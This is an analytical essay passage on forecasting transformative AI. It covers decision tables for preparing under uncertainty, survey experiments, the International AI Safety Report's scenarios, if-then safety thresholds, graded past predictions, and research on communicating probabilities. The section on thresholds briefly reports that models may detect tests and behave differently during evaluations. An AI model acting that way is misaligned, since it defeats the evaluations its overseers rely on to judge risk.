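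Budget forecasts may be a real case of choosing the convenient figure. CBO expects the US economy to grow by 1.8% a year through 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3.0%, which would make the economy about 12% larger after ten years than under CBO's forecast. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?*, a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that growth from AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's calculation. Together with tariffs and lower interest rates, faster growth allows the administration to project that the deficit will halve rather than double. The administration may sincerely expect this, but growth that fast is only one possibility, and it is the one that would spare the government from raising taxes or cutting spending.

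### Preparing for a 20% chance

Ord's own estimate is that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Suppose a government accepts this figure and can prepare now for $10 billion. If AI arrives early, it will do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared country and $20 billion to a prepared one. If AI arrives later, today's preparations will turn out to be useless. (All the costs are invented. The table leaves out damage from a later arrival, which would be the same either way.)

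| | AI arrives within five years (20%) | AI arrives later (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | $30 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Don't prepare | $100 billion | $0 | $20 billion |

Preparing is worthwhile even though it will probably waste $10 billion. An official who treats the 20% chance as zero considers only the "later" column and so doesn't prepare.

Preparing costs $10 billion and saves $80 billion if AI arrives early, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of early arrival is above 10/80, or 12.5%. The government doesn't need to know whether the chance is 15% or 40%, because it should prepare either way. This answers much of the complaint that officials can't act on a range. A range is a problem only if it includes 12.5%, as 5–30% does. Officials then need a further rule, such as maxmin, which picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost.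 Here that option is preparing, at $16 billion rather than $30 billion.

Officials may still hesitate, because four times out of five they will have spent $10 billion with nothing to show for it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord makes a similar point about people who avoid long projects because AI might make the work obsolete. Feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

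The result depends on how well the preparations work. If they reduced the damage only to $60 billion, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival were above 25%, so the government should not pay for them. Waiting can also be sensible if a warning is likely to come in time. Suppose the government could still prepare after a warning, at the same cost and with the same benefit, and there were no false alarms. Waiting would then be cheaper on average if the chance of a warning before an early arrival were above about 43%. Ord's case against waiting therefore depends on his view that a useful warning is unlikely.

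Ord recommends that governments plan for a range of dates instead of just one. They would hedge against AI arriving early and also start on treaties and institutions that take many years to build. Manski, writing about incredible certitude in general, argues that people who plan as if they know the outcome have no reason to diversify or pay for better information.

### Whether an early date makes people want action

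An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that forecasters who worry that a range will encourage delay wouldn't increase public demand for action much by giving one early date instead.

An experiment in March 2024 randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026 in one group, 2030 in another and 2060 in the third. The fourth group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

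According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

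UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) also reports that shorter timelines didn't meaningfully change when participants expected job losses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than the earlier dates. A slightly smaller effect can miss significance, so this doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one. The study could also have missed small effects, since each group had only about 610 people if the groups were equal in size.

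Menon and Zhang varied the predicted date but not how confident the prediction was. No participant read a range or a probability, so the experiment can't show whether a confident forecast influences people more than a hedged one. It does cast doubt on the idea that an early date is enough to create support for policy.

Public opinion may have changed since then. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who already expect disruption might respond differently to an early date. The earlier participants were also members of the public, and a legislator who can start an inquiry or draft a bill might take a date more seriously.

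### How official assessments present the uncertainty

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international assessment of advanced AI, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, to which more than 100 experts contributed. He also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel that reached a similar conclusion in July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only when it is too late to act on it.

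Instead of predicting a date for AGI, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of human support |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
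| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and consider it essential to plan for several of them. This avoids incredible certitude, but they don't say how likely each one is. A minister can't tell whether acceleration has a 2% or a 40% chance, so can't use a calculation like the one above. Without probabilities, officials can also more easily pick the convenient scenario. Bengio and colleagues could reply that any probabilities would rest on disputed judgments, but officials who plan for the scenarios have to make those judgments anyway.

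They do give probabilities for some narrower questions. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters. If this were the early arrival in the decision table, preparing would be the better choice at the specialists' figure, but waiting would be better at the superforecasters'. Officials who saw only the average of 14% would narrowly decide to prepare, and would not know that the decision depended on which group they trusted.

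An annual assessment can also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, and progress since then has made the stalled scenario much less plausible. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates between editions because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

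### Policies that wait for a threshold

Governments and companies can avoid relying on a predicted date by deciding in advance what they will do when AI reaches a measured level of ability. Many AI companies have made such "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, then the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. The commitment works the same way whether tests show this in 2027 or 2040, so people who disagree about timelines can still agree on it.

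According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of them built around such commitments. At their highest risk levels, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development until its safeguards met a set standard, while Meta's framework required Meta to stop development.

Companies also have to decide what to do when test results are unclear. In 2025, several developers couldn't rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution rather than waiting until they were sure.

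But a threshold is useful only if someone can measure whether a model has reached it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently in tests, and that some abilities appear suddenly. The companies also mostly set their own thresholds, and outsiders have no established way to check the risks the companies accept before releasing a model.

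Thresholds based on computing power are easier to measure but become outdated. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, though the rate could be from twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, developers could match a model four years later with about 1/81 of the computing power. At the twofold rate they would need 1/16, and at the sixfold rate about 1/1,300. Models as capable as those a fixed limit was meant to cover would soon fall below it.

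The response also has to be ready when AI reaches the threshold. A company can restrict access to a model in days, but a government can't train inspectors or negotiate a treaty that quickly. For measures that take years, officials would have to set the threshold well below the level of AI that worries them, and how far below depends on how fast they expect AI to progress. So they would still need a forecast, though a rough range might be enough.

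## Whether public AI predictions have been overconfident

Premise 5 of the argument is that prominent AI predictions are more confident than the evidence warrants. People who agree with it are usually thinking of predictions that AI would advance faster than it did. Some famous predictions did make that mistake, but experts and superforecasters who answered surveys have mostly underestimated AI progress.

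### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

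Several of Todd's figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table combines figures from Todd and the panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
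| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3.5 by the end of 2026 (median superforecaster) | 3.1 by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
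| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but AI still passed the forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

The panel's reports mostly support Todd. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the LiveCodeBench Pro score that the median expert had forecast for 2030 almost as soon as the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

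Todd also says that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, published on 8 May, exceeded only the public's median. Still, the record had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and more than seven months of the year remained after METR published its result.

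Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
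| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

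The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. The median expert also thought that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So their tendency to underestimate progress seems specific to AI.

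The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

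Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. This was a sensible compromise, but the number was likely to be wrong whichever trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two points each time will predict scores that are too low.

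### Forecasts that were close or too fast

A group that already expected rapid progress did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

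| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
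| Americans who called computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two measures, underestimated progress on three and overestimated it on SWE-bench. They also overestimated public concern. Even these enthusiasts predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies were making by the end of the year.

The forecasters' accuracy about 2025 doesn't show that they are right about 2030. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Similarly, in the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

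*AI 2027* is the best-known prediction of faster AI progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared how fast each quantity had changed with how fast the scenario said it would. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

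The February figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the second method worse. Individual predictions erred in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%, and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

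At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it placed in 2027, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At a constant 75%, superintelligence would arrive in late 2028 instead of December 2027. That would be a small error by the standards of AI forecasting, and the authors' median forecasts had already been later than the scenario. But the authors graded their own work, and the qualitative predictions left room for judgment.

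### Too slow or too sure

A forecaster who expects progress too late may still have given a wide enough range. The four results from the 2022 tournament look like strong evidence of overprecision. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'.

The four results weren't independent, because general improvements in language models helped with all of them. Someone who gave such improvements a 10% chance, and expected all four results to follow from them, would have been surprised once rather than four times, and an event with a 10% chance isn't very rare. So the tournament is good evidence that the forecasts of AI progress were too low, but weaker evidence that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

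Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts gave 90% confidence intervals for when AI would reach various milestones. When the article was written, only one interval had failed. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. On that record, their ranges were wide enough, but it was still too early to check many of their predictions about later milestones.

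Ranges that look sensible for a group can also hide overprecision among its members. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Suppose that the panel's combined forecast is a well-calibrated bell curve with a variance of 1. Each expert's own forecast is then a narrower bell curve with a variance of 1/2, and its 80% range extends

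1.28 × √(1/2) ≈ 0.91

on either side of the expert's median. If the experts' disagreements are unrelated to the outcome, the gap between an expert's median and the outcome has a variance of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. It will be smaller than 0.91 only about 54% of the time. Ranges that should succeed eight times in ten would therefore succeed little more than five times in ten, even though the panel as a whole was perfectly calibrated.

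This calculation assumes that no expert has better grounds than the others, which is probably not quite true. But it gives a numerical version of Ord's argument that disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for each of them to widen their range.

Forecasters may not account for the uncertainty that comes from how a question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It also notes that wording the question differently produced substantially different answers. A range that covers only the answers suggested by one wording is probably too narrow.

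Medians by themselves don't settle the matter. A researcher whose median for the mathematical breakthrough was 2054 could have given it a 2% chance of happening by 2026, or a 15% chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but its 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. (The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the September result didn't settle it immediately.)

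Todd's formal forecasts had ranges too. By Todd's count, three of the five were on target, and AI progressed much faster than the other two allowed. Two misses in the same direction suggest a tendency to underestimate progress, but five forecasts are too few to say much about whether the ranges were the right width.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario was somewhat too fast, but in August 2026 its most aggressive model assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred three months later. One would expect such errors if the project's ranges were too narrow. This evidence of overconfidence isn't clear-cut, because the 2025 scenario was a most likely path and the second error rests on METR's rough estimate of one company's progress.

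### Confident misses

Individuals have used the most confident language. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The prediction-tracking website AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The number of US radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

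Musk's predictions became firmer as he pushed the dates back. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". By September 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest". If he meant 60% by "probably", he was only moderately wrong, but "for sure" ruled out the delay he later accepted.

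Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The same collection marks this false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Under Todd's rule for company leaders, the prediction would have had up to 18 months to come true.

Sceptics have been just as confident. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt also said that year that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including a Millennium Prize problem, so Schmidt was either right or off by a few months.

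Marcus did better with a more specific claim. He correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of tasks named after him and the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

| Who | What they expected | How sure they sounded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists within five years | "completely obvious" | Too fast, judged by jobs |
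| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2026 | "for sure" | Too fast, by his own later dates |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within six months | No qualifier | Too fast |
| Marcus, on Schmidt's 2025 forecast | No such progress in mathematics | "pure fantasy" | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | No Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 97.7% | Too slow |

The superforecasters' figure looks more careful than the quotations because it is a percentage, but 97.7% is also a very confident forecast.

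### Choosing which predictions to grade

On 4 September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 predictions and had judged five of them. The only one that had come true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The other four had predicted faster progress than occurred. They were Hinton's, Amodei's, one of Musk's, and Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Someone who read only the Ledger would conclude that people overhype AI, while Todd's readers would conclude the opposite.

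The Ledger aims to log the "loudest" public predictions, which rarely include sober forecasts such as those of next year's benchmark scores. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges the same selection bias. Nine of the 12 predictions about 2025 that it grades overestimated AI, but most people who make striking predictions about the near future expect AI to be impressive soon.

Deadlines also make forecasters look too optimistic about the pace of AI, because forecasts that are too early can be graded first. Imagine ten forecasters who each name a different year from 2025 to 2034 for a milestone that arrives in 2030. At the end of 2027, a scorer can grade only three of them, and all three were too early. By the end of 2030, five have turned out too early, one right and four too late. The group had hardly any bias, but every forecast graded before the milestone arrived was too early. The panel's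 questions mostly avoid this problem by asking how high a number will be on a given date, since the outcome can be above or below the forecast.

Grading predictions as "hit" or "missed" also hides the size of the error. A forecaster posting as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false, although AI seems to have solved one just nine months or so after the deadline. The typical researcher's forecast in the December 2024 survey was apparently off by about 28 years, but a scoreboard that graded only claims whose date had passed would not include it until 2054.

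The verdict on Hinton depends heavily on which test a grader picks. He made a claim about how well AI would read scans and gave advice about training radiologists. The Ledger instead checks whether AI displaced radiologists. The growth of the radiology workforce shows that his advice was bad, but not whether AI reads scans better than people do.

Graders can also change the list of predictions. The AI Forecast Ledger had 12 predictions on 15 August and 11 three weeks later. The five verdicts stayed the same, but with so few, one more hit among them would have raised the success rate from 20% to 40%.

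Todd's comparison has a selection problem too. Much of it concerns tests of mathematics and programming, where AI improved especially fast, and it covers a period in which progress was quicker than before. Anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have been wrong on many measures at once. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

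### Prominent forecasters and their audiences

Premise 5 concerns prominent predictions, so a proper test would compare famous and obscure forecasters on the same questions, as Tetlock did with political experts. Neither the panel nor the scoreboards make this comparison for AI. In Todd's comparison, the famous company leaders came closer than the little-known superforecasters, which counts against the view that fame goes with error. But leaders know about models their companies haven't released and help decide what to build next. Their remarks are also often too loose to score, and "six to 18 months" is a generous reading of "six months". By that standard, a leader who gives no range is overprecise, even if the prediction misses by only a short time.

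Many individual public predictions about AI have been overconfident. Nobody in 2025 had grounds to say that superintelligence would "for sure" arrive by the end of 2026, or to call AI mathematics "pure fantasy". But AI predictions in general have not overestimated the speed of progress, and famous forecasters have not done worse than others.

Audience demand explains little of the survey results. The superforecasters who gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance were taking part in a tournament and had no readers to attract. A public wish for closure also wouldn't explain why they expected progress to be too slow, because people who want any definite answer should be as happy with an early date as a late one. Misjudging the trend and the common habit of giving narrow ranges are enough to explain the errors.

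The outcomes of public figures' predictions do not show why the speakers sounded confident. Musk may believe what he says, may be speaking to investors, or may have learned that people listen more when he sounds sure. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask the heads of AI companies for confidential probabilities and compare them with their interviews from the same month. If the private forecasts were just as confident, the speakers would not have been exaggerating for their audiences, although audiences might still have made the most confident speakers famous.

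## Ways of stating uncertainty that keep a forecaster credible

Advanced AI is hard to predict, but forecasters can choose how to express their uncertainty. The table lists seven techniques that might help them do so without losing their audience, each graded "tested on AI forecasts", "tested elsewhere" or "only plausible". None is graded "tested on AI forecasts", because the experiments were about other subjects, such as ball games, volcanoes, vaccines and the climate.

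| Technique | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confident delivery of an uncertain forecast | Tested elsewhere | Also helps forecasters whose numbers are worthless |
| Numbers beside words | Tested elsewhere | Less credit when an unlikely event doesn't happen |
| Ranges that name both ends | Tested elsewhere | Readers may mistake the ends for limits |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | Tested elsewhere | Some true reasons reduce trust |
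| Signs that would change the forecast | Only plausible | The chosen sign may turn out to be a poor measure |
| Scenarios labelled as scenarios | Only plausible | News reports can drop the label |
| A public record with scheduled updates | Only plausible | Revisions can look like indecision |

Confident delivery means stating an uncertain forecast without apologising for it. The invented forecaster would say there is a 50% chance, without starting with "I'm not sure, but". In Gaertig and Simmons's sports experiments, advisors lost credibility for saying they were unsure, but generally not for giving a probability. Her forecast is just as honest without the apology, because a 50% chance already expresses a lot of doubt.

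### Numbers beside words

Even professionals can read the same words for probability differently when no numbers are attached. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls an intelligence estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the chairman of the State Department's planning staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

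Kent and a colleague later drew up a table of five phrases:

| Phrase | Chance that the event happens | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility". Other analysts resisted, including one of those Kent called "poets", who complained of "bogus precision". Kent gave up trying to make everyone use the same vocabulary.

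Even an agreed vocabulary can mislead. The invented forecaster's 10% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2028 falls in Kent's lowest band, so she would have to tell a minister that it will "almost certainly not" arrive by then. Few ministers would prepare for an event described that way, although preparing for a 10% chance of disaster is often sensible.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale, on which "very likely" means more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, by the psychologist David Budescu (2016), describes a test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. They read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. One group got the scale as a separate table, and the other saw the numbers beside the words in every sentence. In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50%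 than the authors intended.

Including numbers in the sentence helped, but most estimates still fell outside the IPCC's ranges. The share within range rose from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 38% to 48% for "likely". Part of the problem was that the IPCC's definitions differed from ordinary usage. When Budescu and three colleagues redefined the words to match that usage, the average share of correct readings in Australian and British samples rose from 26% to about 40%.

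Forecasters may not need the word if they give a numerical range. In a later experiment, about 1,200 people interpreted an intelligence forecast after seeing NATO's scale. When the forecast contained only a word, the median reading was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". A numerical range alone worked as well as a range with a word.

Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% to NATO and 66–100% to the IPCC. When the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, readers could reasonably have taken "likely" to mean any probability from 60% up.

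### How listeners misread probabilities

People misread numbers too. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some the probability of winning, and some both. In one version, an expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning, so the first two groups had equivalent information.

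| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Participants who saw the probability expected a landslide, but thought the candidate was less likely to win than the forecast stated. About 9% of those who saw only a probability gave almost the same number for the candidate's expected vote share, apparently confusing the two. Listeners could similarly take "a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2033" to mean that by 2033 AI will be able to do half of what people can do.

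In a second experiment, 1,171 people played an election game for money. In each of five rounds, they could pay $1 to vote, which they believed would improve their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. A forecast 20 percentage points from even odds reduced voting by about 3.4 points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect. An online game is weak evidence about real elections, but the result suggests that a high probability can make people feel that their actions don't matter. Someone who hears that advanced AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2055 might similarly conclude that nobody can influence it.

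Another common mistake is to think that a 70% forecast was wrong because the event didn't happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated, three in ten such events won't happen. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people to imagine following a financial advisor's forecast about a stock. The advisor either called a large rise "likely" or "unlikely", or gave it about a 70% or 20% chance. Participants rated advisors' credibility at an average of 6.97 when the more probable outcome occurred and 3.92 when it didn't.

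Some loss of credibility is reasonable. Suppose half of all forecasters are well calibrated, and the other half know nothing, so that events they put at 70% happen only half the time. If one of these forecasters gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the probability that the forecaster is well calibrated falls from 50% to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If the event happens, the probability rises to about 58%. A single outcome should therefore change a listener's opinion a little, but it can't show that the forecast was wrong.

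Wording affects how much credibility a forecaster loses when an unlikely event happens. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 291 participants read a volcanologist's forecast about how far lava would flow. When the lava went further than expected, the volcanologist lost the least credibility after saying "20% likelihood" and the most after saying "unlikely". The combination "unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone, so a forecaster who wants to use both should probably put the number first. In the later experiments, a range of probabilities protected the forecaster's credibility about as well as a single figure.

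That seems to favour numbers, but Jenkins and colleagues tested only cases where the unlikely event happened. Collins and Mandel also tested the opposite case. When the stock rose despite the low odds, advisors who had said "20%" were more credible than those who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations. When it didn't rise, "unlikely" did better, by 0.80. If the event really has a 20% chance, the average advantage of the word is roughly

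0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96 ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

A forecaster who cared only about reputation would therefore say "unlikely". Saying "likely" or "70%" made no detectable difference to credibility. The better reason to use numbers is that people understand them more accurately.

Collins and Mandel explain the result by noting that "unlikely" also sounds like advice not to buy the stock, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility of a rise. They recommend giving the forecast in numbers and the advice separately, with reasons.

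### Ranges and reasons

A forecast should give both ends of its range. Stanford News (2019) describes a study in which Americans trusted climate scientists more when their predictions of sea-level rise included both a best case and a worst case. Giving only the worst case didn't increase trust. "AI could surpass humans as soon as next year" and "by 2028 at the latest" also give only one end of a range.

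The gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that some of the uncertainty could not be reduced. This is a problem for AI forecasters, who should make a similar admission. Readers may take the invented forecaster's range of 2028 to 2055 as the earliest and latest possible dates, but she gives a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside it. To be honest, she has to explain this, even if she loses the trust she gained by giving a range.

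A range can also protect a forecaster when later results differ from her estimate. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British adults figures for the safety or effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, with or without a confidence interval. The interval didn't significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to have the vaccine. Participants then learned that new results were worse than the original estimate but just inside the interval. Those who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine. A forecaster who narrows her range to impress people is less likely to have this protection, because later results are more likely to fall outside the range.

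Giving reasons for the uncertainty seems safe, though not especially helpful. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a health authority's statement that an invented vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. In different versions, the authority expressed no uncertainty, expressed uncertainty without explaining it, or attributed it to either the small number of people vaccinated so far or the difficulty of tracking patients. Participants then read that new evidence contradicted the statement. Expressing uncertainty reduced the loss of trust, and according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), explaining the reasons did not appear to do harm.

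Neither of those reasons was disagreement among experts, which audiences tend to react to worse than gaps in the data. AI timelines are uncertain both because experts disagree and because the data are limited. A forecaster could protect her reputation by mentioning the short history of data and leaving out the experts who disagree with her, but that would mislead people about why she is unsure.

### Signs that would change the forecast

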